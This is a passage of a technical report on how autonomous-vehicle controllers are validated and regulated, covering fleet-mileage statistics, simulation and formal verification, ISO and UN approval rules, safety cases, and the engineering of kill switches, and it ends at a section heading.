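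They also calculated how many hours testing alone would take. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, accumulates a million hours daily. If society would tolerate one catastrophic computer failure in that fleet every 1,000 days, the permitted rate is one per billion hours, and testers would need at least a billion hours to check it.

Part of this account is now out of date. Researchers can replay a planner's decisions exactly, and they have measured how often simulated results change. Robotaxi fleets have driven distances that no test programme in 2016 could have paid for. But the problem has also grown, because developers now let learned networks choose the path as well as recognise objects. Nobody has yet found a general way to decide which of several manoeuvres is correct.

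### How far a fleet must drive

Testing on public roads avoids some of these difficulties. The traffic is real, and a crash is easier to recognise than a poor manoeuvre. The formula for repeated runs also works for miles. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of covering m miles without one is (1 − r)^m, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rm). Setting this to 0.05 gives the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below r:

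m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to American roads in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 2.996 by that rate, 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

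That is the easiest case, in which nobody dies. To measure a death rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet has to record about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty of a count of k events is about 1.96/√k at 95 per cent confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before sale.

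### What 271 million driverless miles establish

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles about a week into July.

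Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that crashes with serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent, a difference of 55 crashes. Readers can use these figures to estimate how many crashes each claim is based on. The table's last row uses the 2013 national death rate instead of a local one.

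| Outcome | Expected from human drivers over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Miles without such an event needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 14 million |
| Death | about 3 | no separate comparison | 275 million |

The gap in injury crashes is too large to be due to chance. The data also support the claim about serious crashes, even though it is based on only about three events. A fleet that records three could plausibly have a long-run average of up to nine over the same distance, which is still far below 58.

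The figure for human drivers is less certain than the count of Waymo's crashes, because drivers often fail to report minor collisions to the police. Clubic notes that Waymo corrects the injury figure by 32 per cent to allow for this. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three quarters. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with a national fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the reduction may owe more to automatic emergency braking than to the driving software. That is a fair point about causes, but it matters less to pedestrians, whose safety depends on the whole car.

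Other comparisons also found fewer crashes. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, released its own study in July 2026. Clubic reports that it covered 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. The IIHS study is more persuasive because its source is independent, although it covered fewer miles.

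The advantage also varies by city. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent above that of human drivers. In Phoenix, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, Waymo has 0.58 injury crashes per million miles, about 70 per cent below the human benchmark of only 1.98. A figure averaged over five cities may therefore not hold in a sixth city that has snow.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner, and Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Passing 275 million miles is not enough, because that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. National death rates count every death regardless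 of fault, so a like-for-like comparison must include both. Two deaths raise the distance needed to about 578 million miles, and any others would raise it further. Even that figure is only a rough guide, because city streets have a different death rate from the whole road network, which includes rural roads and motorways.

### When the software changes

All these totals combine miles from different software versions. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir argued that proving safety by mileage would take billions of miles on each build of hardware and software, and that the count would have to restart after every repair. The IIHS study illustrates the delay in such evidence, since the newest driving in it was at least a year and a half old at publication.

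How much engineers can learn about one version from a fleet depends on the outcome they measure. Suppose Waymo ran a single version for a quarter, or 50 million miles. At its past rate, Waymo would expect about 34 injury crashes. A version as bad as human drivers would produce about 189, and engineers would notice within days. A version 30 per cent worse than its predecessor would produce about 44, but chance alone moves such a count by about six either way, so they could not be sure that anything had changed. They would learn almost nothing about the death rate in a quarter, because a version exactly as deadly as the average American driver would have a 58 per cent chance of finishing it without killing anyone.

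Starting from zero after each update is too strict, however, if most of the software is unchanged. Engineers can instead use Bayesian statistics to combine earlier evidence with new results. Say a new version has six injury crashes in its first 5 million miles, a rate of 1.2 per million, where the old version had 0.67. If engineers give the old record full weight, they add its 182 crashes and 271.3 million miles to the new data and get 0.68, so the apparent deterioration vanishes. If they give the old record a tenth of its weight, they get 0.75. If they ignore it, the estimate is 1.2, but it is very uncertain.

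The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on how much weight is given to data from before the software change, and that weight can't be calculated from a formula. It should be high after a change to the route display and low after a whole network is retrained. For deaths, there are so few new data that the choice of weight almost entirely determines the result. A Bayesian calculation is still useful to an authority because the maker has to state the assumption openly, and a reviewer can try a different one.

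### Looking for rare failures on purpose

Ordinary driving is a slow way to find faults because most miles are uneventful. Testers can instead stage dangerous scenes far more often than they occur on the road, then correct for the difference in frequency. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at very short range in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car fails in one of 20 such cases. The overall failure rate is 1/10,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 200,000. Testers would need about 600,000 clean runs to rule out a rate that high if they waited for these cases to occur naturally. If they staged only the dangerous case, they would need 59 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20 in that case.

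In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a car to create dangerous moments at the right time. They report that this sped up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

Such a gain changes what testing is practical, and it is the strongest reply to the argument from mileage. It relies on the true frequency of each dangerous scene and on a simulator whose crashes match real ones, both of which the tester must get from elsewhere. If pedestrians step out at short range ten times as often as assumed, the real rate of failures in that scene is ten times the estimate. The search also covers only dangers that the simulated traffic can produce, so it will miss a fault triggered by an overturned lorry if the simulator has none.

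### What a proof can cover

Formal verification would avoid sampling by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody tested. For a neural network, the claim has the form "for all inputs in the set X, the output lies in the set Y".

A network of two units shows how this works. In many networks, each unit passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Let the first unit compute a = max(0, x) and the second b = max(0, x − 1), and let the output be y = a − b. The engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between 0 and 2. A quick method tracks the range of each unit separately. This shows that a is at most 2 and b is at least 0, so y is at most 2, which is true but too weak to prove the claim. A precise method splits the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below that point,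 b is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. Above it, y = x − (x − 1) = 1, so y never exceeds 1 anywhere in the range.

Each unit that can switch may double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have up to 2^300 cases. Verifiers therefore use quickly computed ranges where those are enough and split cases only where they must. Guy Katz and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reluplex* (2017) on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units and took only five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Katz's team proved, for example, that certain networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The solver also found inputs that violated some other properties, which is just as useful.

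Later tools handle much larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of weights, but mostly for a narrower property called local robustness. A classifier has this property for a given picture if it gives the same answer for every picture that differs from it by no more than a tiny amount in each pixel. An engineer could prove that a network that recognises the pedestrian in one photograph will still recognise them after a little sensor noise is added. The proof covers all noise within the limit, so it deals with one source of variation. However, each photograph needs its own proof, and a change of coat or sunlight alters the pixels far more than the limit allows.

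"Drives safely" is not yet a property of this kind, and faster computers won't make it one. The engineer would first have to define X, the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian about to step out. Nobody has a formula for that set, which is why developers train networks on examples. Defining Y is no easier, because it requires an agreed definition of a good manoeuvre, which testers also lack. Safety also depends on a sequence of decisions and on how other people respond to them, so the proof needs a mathematical model of the street as well as of the network. Even a proof that the planner's path never crosses an object on its list does not protect a pedestrian whom the perception software has left off the list.

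*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, also describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, and lists unpredictable surroundings and black-box components among the main obstacles. It notes that rule-based decision-making is often easier to verify, while machine learning handles large problems better.

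Two case studies show where proof already helps. In the first, engineers verified networks that pick out objects in sonar images for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, along with some aspects of the complete system. In the second, engineers wrote 20 precise requirements for a robot arm meant to grasp space debris, such as choosing the best grasping point and avoiding collision, and checked them before and during operation. Trials on a physical test rig then showed that some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation did not match what the hardware could do. The arm had one target and no traffic around it, and its engineers could list what it had to do.

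## How standards and approval rules deal with unproven controllers

When neither testing nor proof can show whether a learned controller drives safely, authorities have to rely partly on how its maker worked. They can ask which dangers the maker looked for, what it did about them and how it will notice the ones it missed. Four industry standards describe much of this work. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but makers commonly use them to support applications for approval.

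### Faults, and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken wire or a bug in the brake software. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could injure someone (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for the people involved to avoid that harm (C1 to C3). In effect, the sum of the three ratings determines the safety level. A total of 10 gives D, the most demanding level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

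Suppose the hazard is that the car fails to brake for the pedestrian who steps out from behind the parked van. She could die (S3), cars in a city meet pedestrians constantly (E4), and nobody in an empty car could intervene (C3). The total is 10, so the software needs level D. Putting a safety driver with a kill switch in the car may change the third rating. The standard's guidance allows C1 when at least 99 per cent of people could avoid the harm. If the maker could show this for its safety drivers, the total would fall to 8 and the level to B. A kill switch can therefore lower the level ISO 26262 requires of the controller, but only if the maker has evidence about the people who will use it.

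The standard's methods suit a switch much better than a neural network. A stop circuit has one function, and engineers can calculate how often its parts will break. At level D, the target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. For software, the standard recommends tests that run every branch of the code. A network can pass such tests easily because processing a single photograph runs nearly every line of its code. That code is mostly multiplication and addition, and what the network has learned is in the weights.

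A controller can also miss a pedestrian while every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases. Engineers who follow it look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that washes out the camera image, which turn a weakness in the design into a danger. They improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and keep searching for dangerous situations nobody has thought of. The maker sets its own criterion for acceptable remaining risk.

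ISO 21448 fits learned controllers better, but its search for hazards assumes that engineers can name the condition that causes a failure. When small changes to an image can change a network's output, they may find only that it failed on certain images. The standard also classifies situations as hazardous or non-hazardous, but a controller whose outputs vary may stop for a pedestrian in 199 runs of the same situation and hit her in the next. Engineers then have to give the situation a failure rate instead of a label.

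### Standards for AI and for the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Makers must derive safety requirements for each AI component and manage its training data as carefully as a physical part, from specification and labelling to maintenance. They must also analyse the component's errors, argue that it is safe enough and monitor it in use. For the pedestrian, makers would have to specify how many images of partly hidden people the data must contain, in what light and at what distances. The document sets no general minimum number. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues when a subject is too new for a full standard. ISO later revises such specifications, converts them into other documents or withdraws them.

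UL 4600, an American standard that reached its third edition in 2023, sets out what a safety case must address for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman was its principal author. It contains long lists of things to consider, and a maker who leaves out a required item must justify the omission. An independent assessor must review the case. The maker must also choose indicators that would reveal false assumptions once the vehicle is in service. For instance, if the case assumes that the car recognises pedestrians at 40 metres, engineers should record how often it recognises them only at a shorter distance.

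UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving performance. A maker can address every item in the standard and still have a weak argument about the network, so the outcome depends heavily on the assessor's judgment.

### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments have now made the safety case central to international vehicle rules. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS) on 24 June 2026. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The second, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

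Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It would then enter into force on the day of its adoption, around 30 January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives an earlier date, about a month after the vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The global regulation doesn't change national law by itself, since each country decides through its own procedures whether to use it.

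The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. His statement appears in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks the drafting of vehicle rules. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes a driving requirement from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". But the firm found no quantitative performance limits in the draft.

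A maker first needs a safety management system, meaning its procedures and responsibilities for keeping its vehicles safe. UN News (2026) reports that this system must cover the whole life of the ADS and undergo audits. An auditor might ask who can block a software release after a failed test, and whether that person has ever done so. Because the audit examines the company, run-to-run variation in the controller does not affect it, and a well-run company can pass even if its controller hits pedestrians.

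The safety case covers the vehicle and must show that its ADS is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain, which the maker has to describe. Makers draw the evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and must show that each test environment is credible. A maker using a simulator therefore has to explain where its results can be trusted. This requirement is especially useful for a controller whose outputs vary, because the simulator may cause some of the variation, as Osikowicz and colleagues found in CARLA.

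The authority or its test house then runs confirmatory tests. Draft guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let assessors choose scenes inside, at the edge of or outside the design domain, and run them in simulation if the simulator is good enough. If the car has a collision during these tests, the maker must find the root cause and, if the ADS contributed, show how it dealt with the problem before approval. This is sensible, but one successful run is weak evidence about a controller that fails once in 200 runs.

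After sale, makers must monitor their vehicles, investigate dangerous events and report them to the authorities. The vehicles must also store safety-related data for this purpose. In a proposal for the guidance, SAE suggested that a performance shortfall should count as an unreasonable risk only when its frequency and severity make it one. Frequency is the right measure for a controller whose outputs vary, but an authority may have to wait a long time to determine it for a rare failure.

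### The careful driver as a benchmark

An ADS must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which makers would explain how they apply this benchmark, with no single approach given priority. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) gives possible approaches, which include comparing the ADS with a reference driver and with the behaviour expected of a good driver.

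The choice can decide whether the controller passes. Suppose the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the controller brakes 0.2 seconds late and hits her at 17 km/h. A reference driver who meets her at the same speed and takes 0.75 seconds to react would cover 10.4 metres before braking and hit her at about 41 km/h. By this comparison the controller is much safer than a person, and it passes. But a careful driver may have slowed to 30 km/h on seeing that the van could hide somebody. With the same reaction time and braking, that driver would stop after 11.2 metres, before reaching her, so the controller fails this second comparison.

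### The required fallback and the place of AI

The UN rules distinguish two classes of ADS feature. One can hand the driving to a fallback user, a person in the vehicle who must be ready to take over. The other has no fallback user, so the ADS must always carry out the fallback itself. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) stresses that both classes must aim to stop in a safe location, in line with traffic rules, after leaving the design domain.

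This fallback cannot replace a kill switch, because the ADS decides when to start it. If the controller fails to detect the pedestrian, nothing prompts it to start the fallback. The rules are also incomplete on what a person can do. In May 2026, the drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions do not address, and deactivation of the ADS among those that need amendment or improvement. Its experts had also recommended holding back a passage of guidance on the fallback until the next phase of work, because the group had not fully explored how the two classes differ.

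China has published a more specific standard, GB 44721:2026. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the fallback user of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim for the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes that manoeuvre unsafe. It must not prevent the user from intervening, and nobody can reactivate the system until the car has been restarted. A tester can check most of these points on a track.

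The UN rules prescribe no particular technology, so they permit an end-to-end controller. CLEPA and OICA, the industry bodies for suppliers and carmakers, argued in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) that existing UN rules still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it. Their *ADS* (2025) proposed a clarification of the draft global regulation's statement on artificial intelligence. France was less confident, and its expert raised concerns about transparency and wanted authorities to be able to check that such systems work properly, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

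Negotiators have largely agreed on how to treat retraining. A UN working document on AI in vehicles describes regulated safety systems as not learning on the road. A retrained network counts as a new version, which the maker must validate again and release under UN Regulation No. 156, the rule on software updates. Freezing the weights lets the authority approve a specific version, although the car's driving can still vary with noise, timing and random draws.

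### Europe and the United States

The EU had its own approval route before the UN vote. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets uniform procedures for the type approval of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves in designated car parks. Approval authorities or their test houses assess the automated driving system against technical specifications. A 2026 amendment added a separate annex for automated parking.

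The 2022 text also gives an indicative figure, which the UN drafters avoided. It mentions one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion for putting an ADS on the market. A maker would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate this rate at 95 per cent confidence. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 11 million hours. No maker could prove by driving before approval that it meets the criterion, but the criterion is still useful because a reviewer can compare it with the assumptions in a safety case.

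American law leaves less room for a safety case. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, and a federal appeals court ruled in *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972) that compliance tests must therefore be able to give identical results under identical conditions and must not rely on an assessor's opinion. A requirement to "drive safely past parked vans" would fail on both points, but a requirement that a stop button halt the car within a given distance could pass. NHTSA could therefore regulate a kill switch more easily than the controller.

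NHTSA took part in the UN drafting and, in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), asked the public whether the global regulation was feasible, whether it conflicted with US standards and how it might affect innovation. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not turn the UN text into federal rules, though manufacturers may follow it voluntarily. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand NHTSA's powers over ADS and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. For now, a manufacturer can put a controller whose outputs vary on American roads without federal approval of its driving, if the vehicle meets the ordinary safety standards and the state allows it.

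### One scene as a safety case

Suppose a maker wants approval to run cars with safety drivers on city streets, and part of its case covers pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. The figures below are invented, but the method is typical.

| Part of the case | What the maker presents | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car hits fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these pedestrians | Would a competent and careful driver do better? |
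| Argument | A collision requires the controller to fail (1 in 2,000) and the safety driver to fail as well (1 in 5); 1/2,000 × 1/5 = 1/10,000 | Could one cause make both fail? |
| Evidence on the controller | 6,000 clean simulated runs with different seeds, speeds, distances and light, plus track runs to check the simulator | Do these conditions match the streets? |
| Evidence on the switch | Repeated stops from 50 km/h on a track, some with the controller frozen | Does the switch work whatever the controller is doing? |
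| Evidence on the person | Safety drivers stopped the car in time in all 14 staged failures | Did they know that a failure was coming? |

At 95 per cent confidence, 6,000 runs without a failure are just enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 2,000, and 14 trials without a failure are just enough to support one below 1 in 5. We can be at least 90 per cent confident that both limits hold.

The maker divides the controller's estimated risk by five because of the kill switch, and the reviewer should examine this step most closely. Suppose the maker staged all 14 failures with the pedestrian 40 metres ahead. A safety driver who needs one second to respond travels 13.9 metres before braking and another 13.8 metres while stopping, which leaves 12 metres to spare. If the pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the same driver has about one metre left when the brakes come on. The switch then prevents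 almost no collisions, and the risk is close to the controller's own 1 in 2,000, which is five times the claimed limit.

The multiplication also assumes that the two failures are independent. Low sun can blind the camera and the safety driver at once, which makes the true risk higher than the product of their probabilities. The maker could leave the switch out of the calculation and make about 30,000 clean runs with the controller alone. It could also have the car slow down beside parked vans, which helps at every distance.

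The kill switch better supports a different claim, that the car will not keep driving after it has shown a fault. If the car mounts a kerb or starts down a closed road, a person may have several seconds to act, and track tests can show that the stop command works.

### How far to trust a safety case

Supporters regard this flexibility as the main advantage of a safety case. A fixed test covers only the scenes its writers chose, and a maker can train a network to do well on them. A safety case can cover a delivery robot or a motorway lorry without a new rule for each. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), praises the UN rules as technology-neutral and expects them to prevent fragmented national approaches. Supporters can also point out that a safety case, unlike a single pass-or-fail run, can include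 failure rates and confidence levels.

Critics object that the maker selects the claim, the benchmark and most of the evidence. The UN guidance gives them some grounds for concern. The European Commission's proposed text on "sufficient" testing of the fallback no longer mentions the number of users or statistical methods for choosing that number. It would instead encourage makers to explain their choice of scenes. Another Commission proposal encourages calculating how many test participants are needed, but guidance creates no obligations. Test laboratories also would not need accreditation under the usual international standard.

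A careless safety case can miss a fatal danger. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork. A carmaker whose cars had driven millions of miles without incident could easily make the same mistake.

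The assessor's skill matters even more under the 1958 treaty, because other countries accept the approval that one authority grants. When Switzerland asked what competence approval authorities must have, the United Kingdom replied that the requirement applies only to the authority that grants the approval. A maker could therefore apply where it expects the easiest review. The drafting group has listed mutual recognition for further work.

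The critics are right about the weak points, but returning to fixed tests would not solve the problem, because such tests reveal little about a controller whose outputs vary. An authority could require the maker to state in every safety case the tolerated failure rate, the number of runs and the conditions from which it drew them. The authority could then repeat a random sample of the runs itself. The UN rules allow this because assessors can demand more tests. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. The drafting group's successor plans to discuss end-to-end systems and the careful-driver benchmark in The Hague in December 2026, and final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029.

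## How a kill switch brings the vehicle to a stop

An authority can test a stop function with repeatable methods that don't work for a learned controller, if engineers have kept the function simple and separate from that controller. When a person presses a stop button, a contact opens, and a wire or radio link carries the change to the vehicle's stop logic. The logic overrides the driving controller, the brakes slow the vehicle, and a parking brake or similar device holds it until a person lets it move again. If any step fails, the vehicle may keep driving, so designers try to make each likely failure stop the vehicle too.

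### From the button to the vehicle

Current flows through closed contacts in an emergency stop button whenever the vehicle is allowed to drive, and pressing the button interrupts it. A broken wire or a loose plug also interrupts the current, so the vehicle stops and a mechanic finds the fault. If pressing the button instead closed a circuit, as a doorbell does, nobody would discover a broken wire until somebody pressed the button and nothing happened.

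Contacts can also weld together. ISO 13850, the machinery standard for emergency stops, therefore requires a button that mechanically forces its contacts apart and then latches. Designers usually add a second pair of contacts in case the first pair fails.

A radio link needs more care. If a car receives nothing from its remote operator, there may be no reason to stop, or the link may have failed. The operator's station therefore usually sends a heartbeat, a short "still connected" message, at fixed intervals. The car stops if the messages cease.

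The designer has to choose how many missing messages to tolerate. Suppose the station sends ten a second and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. If losses are independent, three in a row go missing about once in 28 hours of driving, and five in a row about once in 280,000 hours. Waiting for five instead of three avoids nearly all the false stops, but it delays every real stop by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Real losses come in bursts, for example in a tunnel, so false stops will be more common than these figures.

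### Taking command from the controller

The remote stop that is cheapest to build sends the driving controller a command to stop the vehicle. It fails when it is needed most, when the controller has frozen or is accelerating because of a fault. A kill switch therefore needs its own connection to the brakes. It must also block the controller's commands to the motor, or the motor may push against the brakes.

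Formula Student, a competition in which university teams build small racing cars, has a driverless class. Its *Driverless Specification 2026* (2026) lists a remote emergency system and an emergency brake system, and the 2026 rules require a relay in the remote system to switch the emergency brake. A relay is an electrically operated switch with no software, so a programming error in the driving controller cannot hold it closed.

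The 2026 rules also no longer require the same relay to cut power to the steering motor. A team can now let its car keep steering while the emergency brake stops it. This helps if the car is in a bend and the steering software still works, but the stop then depends partly on the system that the person has just decided not to trust.

Rule books from earlier seasons required the emergency brake to start slowing the car within 0.2 seconds of the trigger, with an average deceleration above 8 metres per second squared on a dry track. A car at 40 km/h that only just met both limits would stop in 9.9 metres. The published list of changes for 2026 includes no change to either limit, but it extends the definition of an unsafe stop, which carries a penalty, to a car that fails to keep its expected orientation, for instance by spinning.

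### Three ways of stopping

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power supply.

| Stop category | What happens | Example in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off at once | A lorry releases the air pressure that holds its spring brakes open |
| 1 | The machine stops under power, then the power goes off | A second computer steers and brakes the car to a halt, then shuts the system down |
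| 2 | The machine stops under power, and the power stays on | A DARPA robot halts in its normal stop mode and can drive on later |

ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power might start moving again after another fault.

Category 0 is the simplest and suits many factory machines, which come to rest soon after they lose power. But a car travelling at 50 km/h can roll for several hundred metres on a level road if the switch only disconnects the motor. It therefore needs brakes that apply when the power fails, as a lorry's do. In a lorry, compressed air holds the brakes off against strong springs, which press them on if the air is lost.

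A spring brake can only brake at full force, though, which isn't always the best choice. Full braking can make the wheels slide on a wet road or leave the car on a railway crossing. A category 1 stop can adapt to the road, but it depends on a computer, sensors and a power supply that must still work after whatever went wrong.

### Braking after a total electronic failure

In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues describe an emergency stop that adapts to traffic but needs no electronics once it begins. A tank of pressurized hydraulic fluid connects to the brakes through valves. While the car's electronics still work, a planning program keeps calculating how hard the car should brake if everything failed in the next moment, and sets one valve accordingly. A second valve stays shut as long as it receives a periodic signal. When the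 signal stops, this valve opens and the fluid applies the brakes with the force already set.

*Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that chooses a new braking rate every 0.25 seconds, between 1 and 9 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, the vehicle stops in 96 metres at the lowest rate and about 11 metres at the highest. Gentle braking is safer when a lorry is close behind and the road ahead is clear, but a car approaching a junction may need to brake hard.

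The adjustable valve takes up to 0.08 seconds to move, so if a failure occurs in a given interval, there is up to a 32 per cent chance that the valve will be between two settings. This could be dangerous near a railway crossing. One setting might stop the car before the tracks and the next one beyond them, but a setting in between would stop it on the tracks. The Karlsruhe team added a third valve that selects a constant setting, such as full braking, while the adjustable valve moves through a dangerous range.

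The team installed the hydraulic part in a Volkswagen Golf and made 70 test stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h. They disabled the anti-lock brakes because these would not work after a real failure. For a given speed and valve setting, the braking distance varied by less than 6 metres. That is accurate enough to choose between stopping before and after a junction, but not to stop just short of a pedestrian.

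These results come from a good road surface, and the team tested the planning program only in simulation. The plan also assumes that a lock holds the steering wheel at its last angle, but nobody had built that lock. In separate tests with the steering held straight, the car's sideways position typically varied by less than a metre after 90 metres.

This design applies the brakes when a signal is lost, without a person deciding to stop the vehicle. A maker could turn it into a kill switch by adding a button that interrupts the signal, and the same brakes would then stop the vehicle in either case.

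### Staying stopped and starting again

A vehicle stopped on a slope can roll away if its brakes lose hydraulic pressure or its battery runs down. It needs a mechanical hold, such as a parking brake that an electric motor tightens and that stays tight without power.

Restarting is risky because people approach a stopped vehicle. Someone may be kneeling beside a wheel when a colleague releases the button. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems on machines, therefore requires a separate start command after the button's release and the manual reset. The standard also covers where the reset control is placed, so that nobody resets the machine while a person is in the danger zone. A remote operator would need cameras that show the area right around the vehicle, including the blind spots beside its wheels.

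Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, followed this sequence in a prototype for autonomous vehicles in confined areas such as ports and mines. They built it at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden with support from Volvo Group. After an emergency stop, a person has to twist the button to release it and then press a separate reset button. The system responds when someone presses the reset button, not while it is held down, so a jammed button doesn't trigger a reset. The prototype then repeats its start-up checks before it permits driving.

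### How often the switch may fail

ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, using five performance levels from a to e. For a kill switch, a dangerous failure is one that leaves it unable to stop the vehicle. The last column below applies each level's upper limit to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Most failures a year in the fleet |
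|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 365 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 37 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 11 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 4 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.4 |

A failed kill switch does no harm until somebody needs it, so the failure can go unnoticed for months. Regular self-tests reveal it sooner.

ISO 13850 requires at least performance level c for any emergency stop. Designers determine the level they need by rating the severity of the harm, exposure to the hazard and the chance of avoiding harm, much as they do under ISO 26262. A vehicle that drives among pedestrians can kill and is constantly near people, so its emergency stop needs level d or e. These letters don't correspond to those in ISO 26262, where level D is stricter than performance level d.

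Engineers reach the higher levels mainly by duplicating parts. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken when someone presses the button. If two channels fail independently, the chance that both are broken is 1 in a million. But if 2 per cent of failures come from a cause that disables both channels, such as water in a shared connector, the chance rises to about 1 in 48,000. Shared causes account for nearly all the remaining risk, so a third identical channel would hardly reduce it.

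### A prototype with two channels

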